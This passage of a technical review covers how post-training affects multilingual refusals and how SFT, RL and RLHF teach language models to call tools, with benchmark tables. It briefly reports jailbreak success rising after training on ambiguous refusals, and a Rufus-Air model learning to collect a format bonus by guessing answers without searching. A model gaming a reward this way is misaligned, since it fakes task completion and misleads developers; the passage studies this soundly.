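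English training, however, reduced the smaller model's share of replies in the user's own language by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English still withholds harmful help, but a user who writes in Czech may not understand why the model declined. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the requests, nearly always refused with the same English sentence. The larger Llama model continued to answer in the user's language after every kind of training.

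These experiments may overstate how easily refusals transfer. Meta had trained the original models to refuse, and removing that behaviour may have left intact much of what they had learned in other languages. If so, English pairs could restore refusals more easily than they could teach them to a base model. Every training pair preferred a refusal, so the models that gave few harmful answers could also be refusing harmless requests. Their scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed, but that test would not detect such refusals. Since every version used DPO, the results don't show whether refusals learned through SFT would transfer as well.

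Transfer is weaker in languages with much less text than Latvian or Slovenian. Lemofouet and colleagues identify uneven pretraining as the main cause. They cite Shen and colleagues (2024), who found that safety training mainly helped in languages that were well represented in pretraining. By contrast, detoxification using DPO on English pairs worked across 17 languages, though those languages were also better resourced.

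Later SFT can weaken refusals too. Lemofouet and colleagues describe experiments in which fine-tuning on a new language made models less safe even when the examples were harmless. In another study, researchers trained multilingual models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on the unfiltered refusals raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous ones made the increase smaller.

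Translated training data are also limited because they mostly cover harms that matter to English speakers. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. A model could refuse every translated English request and still make this mistake, because avoiding it requires knowing what the products are.

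## Which stage teaches a model to call tools?

SFT can teach a model to write correct tool calls, especially for requests like those in its training data. RL can do this too, and a program can often supply the reward by checking the call or the finished task. Whether a model learns not to call a tool when it doesn't need one depends on both the SFT examples and the RL rewards.

### The parts of a tool call

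A tool call is text that other software reads and carries out, such as a web search or a database query. Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Oslo tomorrow, and the prompt describes a weather tool. The right call might be

`get_weather(city="Oslo", day="tomorrow")`

The software runs the call and adds the forecast to the conversation. The model then answers the user or makes another call.

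| Part of the task | What an SFT example can show | What a reward can check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a valid call | The brackets, commas and quotation marks | Whether the software can read the call |
| Choosing the tool and arguments | "Oslo" as the city and "tomorrow" as the day | Whether names and values match a reference call |
| Deciding whether to call | A direct answer to a question about Norway's capital | Whether the model makes no call when the reference has none |
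| Working over several steps | A second attempt after an error message | Whether the final answer, or the final state of a database, is right |

The SFT loss treats the day as one token among many, although a wrong day makes the forecast useless. A reward can give it more weight. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, score a call with

reward = F + 6 · (n + k + v) / S − 3

F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. The terms n and k measure how much the tool names and argument names overlap with the reference, v counts the correct values, and S is the highest possible total of the three, which is 4 for the weather call. The correct call earns 4 points. Writing "today" instead of "tomorrow" earns 2.5, and leaving out the day earns 1.75. GRPO can therefore learn from the differences between attempts even when all of them are wrong.

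Other researchers have chosen different rewards. According to *MATCH* (2026), Tool-N1 uses a pass/fail reward, while Tool-Zero changes how strictly it scores the parts of a call as training goes on.

### Function calling in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data had about 228,000 tool-use prompts, roughly a tenth of the total. None of them went into the DPO data, and Ettinger and colleagues describe the RL data as general chat, mathematics and code.

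In about 200,000 of the SFT examples, language models invented the whole exchange, including the user's requests and the tools' replies. This let the developers cover 42,600 different functions. About 29,000 more examples record GPT-4.1-mini searching scientific papers and GPT-5 searching the web with real tools. Because these examples came from other models, what Olmo learned may not be due to SFT alone.

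| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RL | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 48.9 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 57.0 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| SimpleQA, with web search | 74.2 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| LitQA2, with paper search | 38.0 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 47.6 | 53.3 | 55.6 |

BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model chooses the right functions and argument values. DPO and RL together added less than two points to either model's score, so the models could write calls almost as well after SFT as they could when finished. But Ettinger and colleagues give no BFCL score from before this SFT stage, so the gain from SFT is unknown. DPO and RL also included no tool-use data, and RL on function calls might have added more.

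The other two benchmarks score the final answer. DPO raised SimpleQA scores by 5.6 and 3.0 points without any tool-use prompts. Without tools, the final 7B model answered only 3.3% of these questions correctly, so the gain probably came from better searches or better use of the results. LitQA2 had only 75 questions, so a five-point change there is about four questions.

### SFT and RL on the same tasks

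Qian and colleagues trained four small models on 4,000 tool-use examples, using either SFT or GRPO. They also tried SFT on 400 examples followed by GRPO. These are the overall BFCL scores:

| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.4% | 40.7% | 46.2% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0% | 36.5% | 58.4% | 39.3% |
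| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 44.2% | 44.1% | 42.5% |

GRPO beat SFT by 5.5 to 22 points on the Qwen models and matched it on Llama. Some SFT beforehand made GRPO less effective on all four models. Qian and colleagues suggest that the models memorised the SFT examples. However, all four had already been through their developers' post-training, so the results don't show that RL can teach tool calling to a base model without SFT.

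GRPO also trained on many more answers than SFT. It sampled four per prompt in each of 15 passes, or about 240,000 in total. Unlike Hou and colleagues, who studied reasoning, Qian and colleagues didn't train with SFT on a comparable number of correct answers.

The 7B model did better with GRPO than with SFT partly because SFT made it worse. Bamboogle is a set of questions that require combining several facts. With a web search tool, the model scored 69.6% on Bamboogle before training, 30.4% after SFT, and 72.0% after GRPO.

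A larger comparison favours SFT. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) trained six post-trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the public datasets xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive. They used LoRA for SFT. When they combined SFT with RL, they gave each method half the examples. They counted a call as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from trivial differences such as capitalisation.

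When the test came from the same dataset as the training examples, SFT did best in 15 of 18 cases. In the other 54 cases, GRPO was best in 29, SFT in 19 and the combination in 6. Across those 54, GRPO led SFT by less than one point on average. But 18 of them used models trained on a mixture of all three datasets, so the test data weren't really unfamiliar. Without those 18 cases, GRPO's average lead rises to about 1.4 points.

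Individual results also differ widely from the averages, in both directions. The next table gives the six models' average accuracy on the xLAM test, which was 73.7% before this training.

| Training data | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 87.8% | 83.2% | 84.4% |
| ToolACE | 75.3% | 62.6% | 62.0% |
| Glaive | 64.8% | 76.5% | 65.1% |
| Mixture of all three | 82.5% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

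GRPO transferred much better than SFT when trained on Glaive, and much worse when trained on ToolACE. The share of examples that require no tool call doesn't explain why GRPO did badly only after ToolACE. Training on many such examples could make a model reluctant to use tools, but Glaive has a larger share of them (73%) than ToolACE (56%), and xLAM has none.

The technique used for SFT matters too. The 4B model's accuracy on ToolACE was 28.1% before training. Laskar and colleagues found that it rose to 30.4% after SFT with LoRA but fell to 22.8% after SFT on all the weights. A poor result after SFT, such as that of Qian and colleagues' 7B model, may therefore be due to how the researchers ran SFT as well as to its objective.

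Laskar and colleagues found that SFT transferred well when the dataset was suitable, so *MATCH*'s statement that imitation generalises poorly to unfamiliar tools is too general. Training data can also encourage a model to read a tool's description instead of memorising its name. Qian and colleagues used random tool and argument names in a quarter of their examples for this purpose. They trained their SFT models on the same examples, but the 3B model still did best after GRPO on programming languages absent from training.

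### Calls the model does not need

Part of BFCL offers only tools that don't fit the request, so the model should make no call. In Qian and colleagues' study, the two larger Qwen models correctly made no call 85% and 77% of the time after GRPO, compared with 75% and 72% after SFT. For the smallest Qwen model and for Llama, SFT scored about 15 points higher than GRPO. Qian and colleagues present this test as a goal that was absent from training, but half of their training examples came from ToolACE, which they describe as teaching a model when to call a tool and when to answer directly.

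An unsuitable reward can make needless calls much more common. When Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning, the smallest Qwen model's score on this test fell from 56% to under 5%.

In many newer systems, the reward depends only on the final answer, and the SFT data then strongly affect how often the model uses tools. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an image-and-text model, to zoom in on pictures and run code. They made three SFT datasets of 2,000 examples each, which differed in the number of calls per tool-using example. The three resulting models then went through identical RL.

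| Calls per tool-using SFT example | Questions with a call after SFT | Questions with a call after RL | Accuracy after RL, with tools | Accuracy after RL, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The version that had seen the most calls in SFT almost stopped making them during RL. A simplified model of the training explains why. For a given question, let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the success rate of those attempts, and D the success rate of the rest. Then

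rate of change of I = I(1 − I)(C − D)

If half of the attempts use a tool, and those attempts succeed 40% of the time while the others succeed 60% of the time, the rate is −0.05 and tool use declines. If tools make no difference, C equals D and training does not discourage tool use. This fits the version trained on single calls, which used a tool on three-quarters of the questions after RL but was no more accurate as a result.

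Hu and colleagues suspect that the examples with many calls worked badly because they contained little reasoning before each call, 161 tokens on average compared with 623 in the single-call data. To test this, they kept only the examples with the most reasoning before each call, a quarter of the original training text, and repeated them to keep the total amount of SFT about the same. After the same RL, the resulting model was more accurate than the original on all five benchmarks. It also did better than a model trained on a random selection, which supports their explanation.

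Developers can also discourage needless calls through the reward. OTC-PO, another method that *MATCH* describes, penalizes inefficient calling. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) adjusts the reward for using a tool based on an estimate of how much the tool helps. It also reports worse results when RL started without an SFT stage.

### Rufus-Air and the place of RLHF

If an assistant writes that it has booked a flight, a reward model that scores only this message can't verify the booking, but a program can check the database. RL for tool use therefore mostly uses verifiable rewards (RLVR). When the result is a written answer, a language model often compares it with a reference answer. This check is less reliable, but it still measures whether the answer is correct rather than whether people like it.

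*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon used these rewards to train GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model with 106 billion parameters. The team ran SFT followed by seven RL stages. Most of the rewards that a model could easily exploit came late in the sequence, and RLHF came last.

| RL stage, in order | Source of the reward | Scores before and after the stage |
|---|---|---|
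| Reasoning | Programs | GPQA (science): 68.2 → 73.5 |
| Coding | Tests of the code | LiveCodeBench: 68.6 → 75.9 |
| Instruction-following | Programs and a language-model judge | IFBench: 63.8 → 77.8 |
| General agent | Check of the final database state | MCP-Atlas: 35.0 → 42.8; Tau2-Retail: 74.0 → 83.8 |
| Coding agent | Tests of the finished work | SWE-bench Verified: 65.6 → 67.8; Terminal-Bench 2.1: 38.8 → 40.2 |
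| Search agent | Language-model judge with a reference answer | BrowseComp: 34.2 → 37.2; Seal-0: 48.6 → 54.0 |
| RLHF | Reward model | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts: 83.1 → 89.1; creative writing: 38.6 → 53.0 |

SFT had already taught the model much about using tools. Nearly half of its nine million examples showed a model working as an agent, with tools or in a software environment. Before any RL with tools, the model scored 35.0 on MCP-Atlas, close to the 35.9 of the official GLM-4.5-Air release, whose developer had also used RL. But Chang and colleagues didn't report a tool-use score directly after SFT, and the three RL stages between SFT and this test may have helped.

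The general-agent stage then used only about 2,000 tasks. In one, the model had to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks, and a program checked the music service's database afterwards. The training environments were synthetic, while MCP-Atlas has 220 tools on real servers, so the 7.8-point gain suggests the training carried over to unfamiliar tools.

RL can improve how a model uses tools over many steps. During search training, the number of sampled attempts with more than 45 calls rose from 49 to 133, and the share of them that succeeded rose from 24% to 43%. An early version of the reward included a bonus for stating an answer in the right format, and the model learned to get it by guessing without searching. The team removed the bonus and gave positive rewards only after at least two successful calls.

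For RLHF, the team used an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters and collected no new human judgements. It trained on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. It left out instruction-following and agentic prompts because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met complex constraints.

The largest reported gains were in open-ended answers, by 6.0 points on hard prompts and 14.4 on creative writing. The other benchmarks that the team monitored during RLHF hardly moved. IFBench went from 80.0 to 80.7, and two mathematics tests changed by −1.25 points and zero. (The IFBench scores come from separate evaluations, so they don't continue those in the table.)

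RLHF's effect on tool use is less certain. In separate evaluations of the checkpoints before and after RLHF, the BrowseComp score went from 37.2 to 37.1 and the Seal-0 score fell from 54.0 to 51.4. Chang and colleagues decline to attribute the Seal-0 drop to any one stage, although RLHF was the only stage between those two checkpoints. They have no before-and-after scores for MCP-Atlas or the coding-agent benchmarks.

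Preference tuning could still help with tool use despite the reward model's failure on agentic prompts, since DPO made agents more careful in Plaut's safety experiments.
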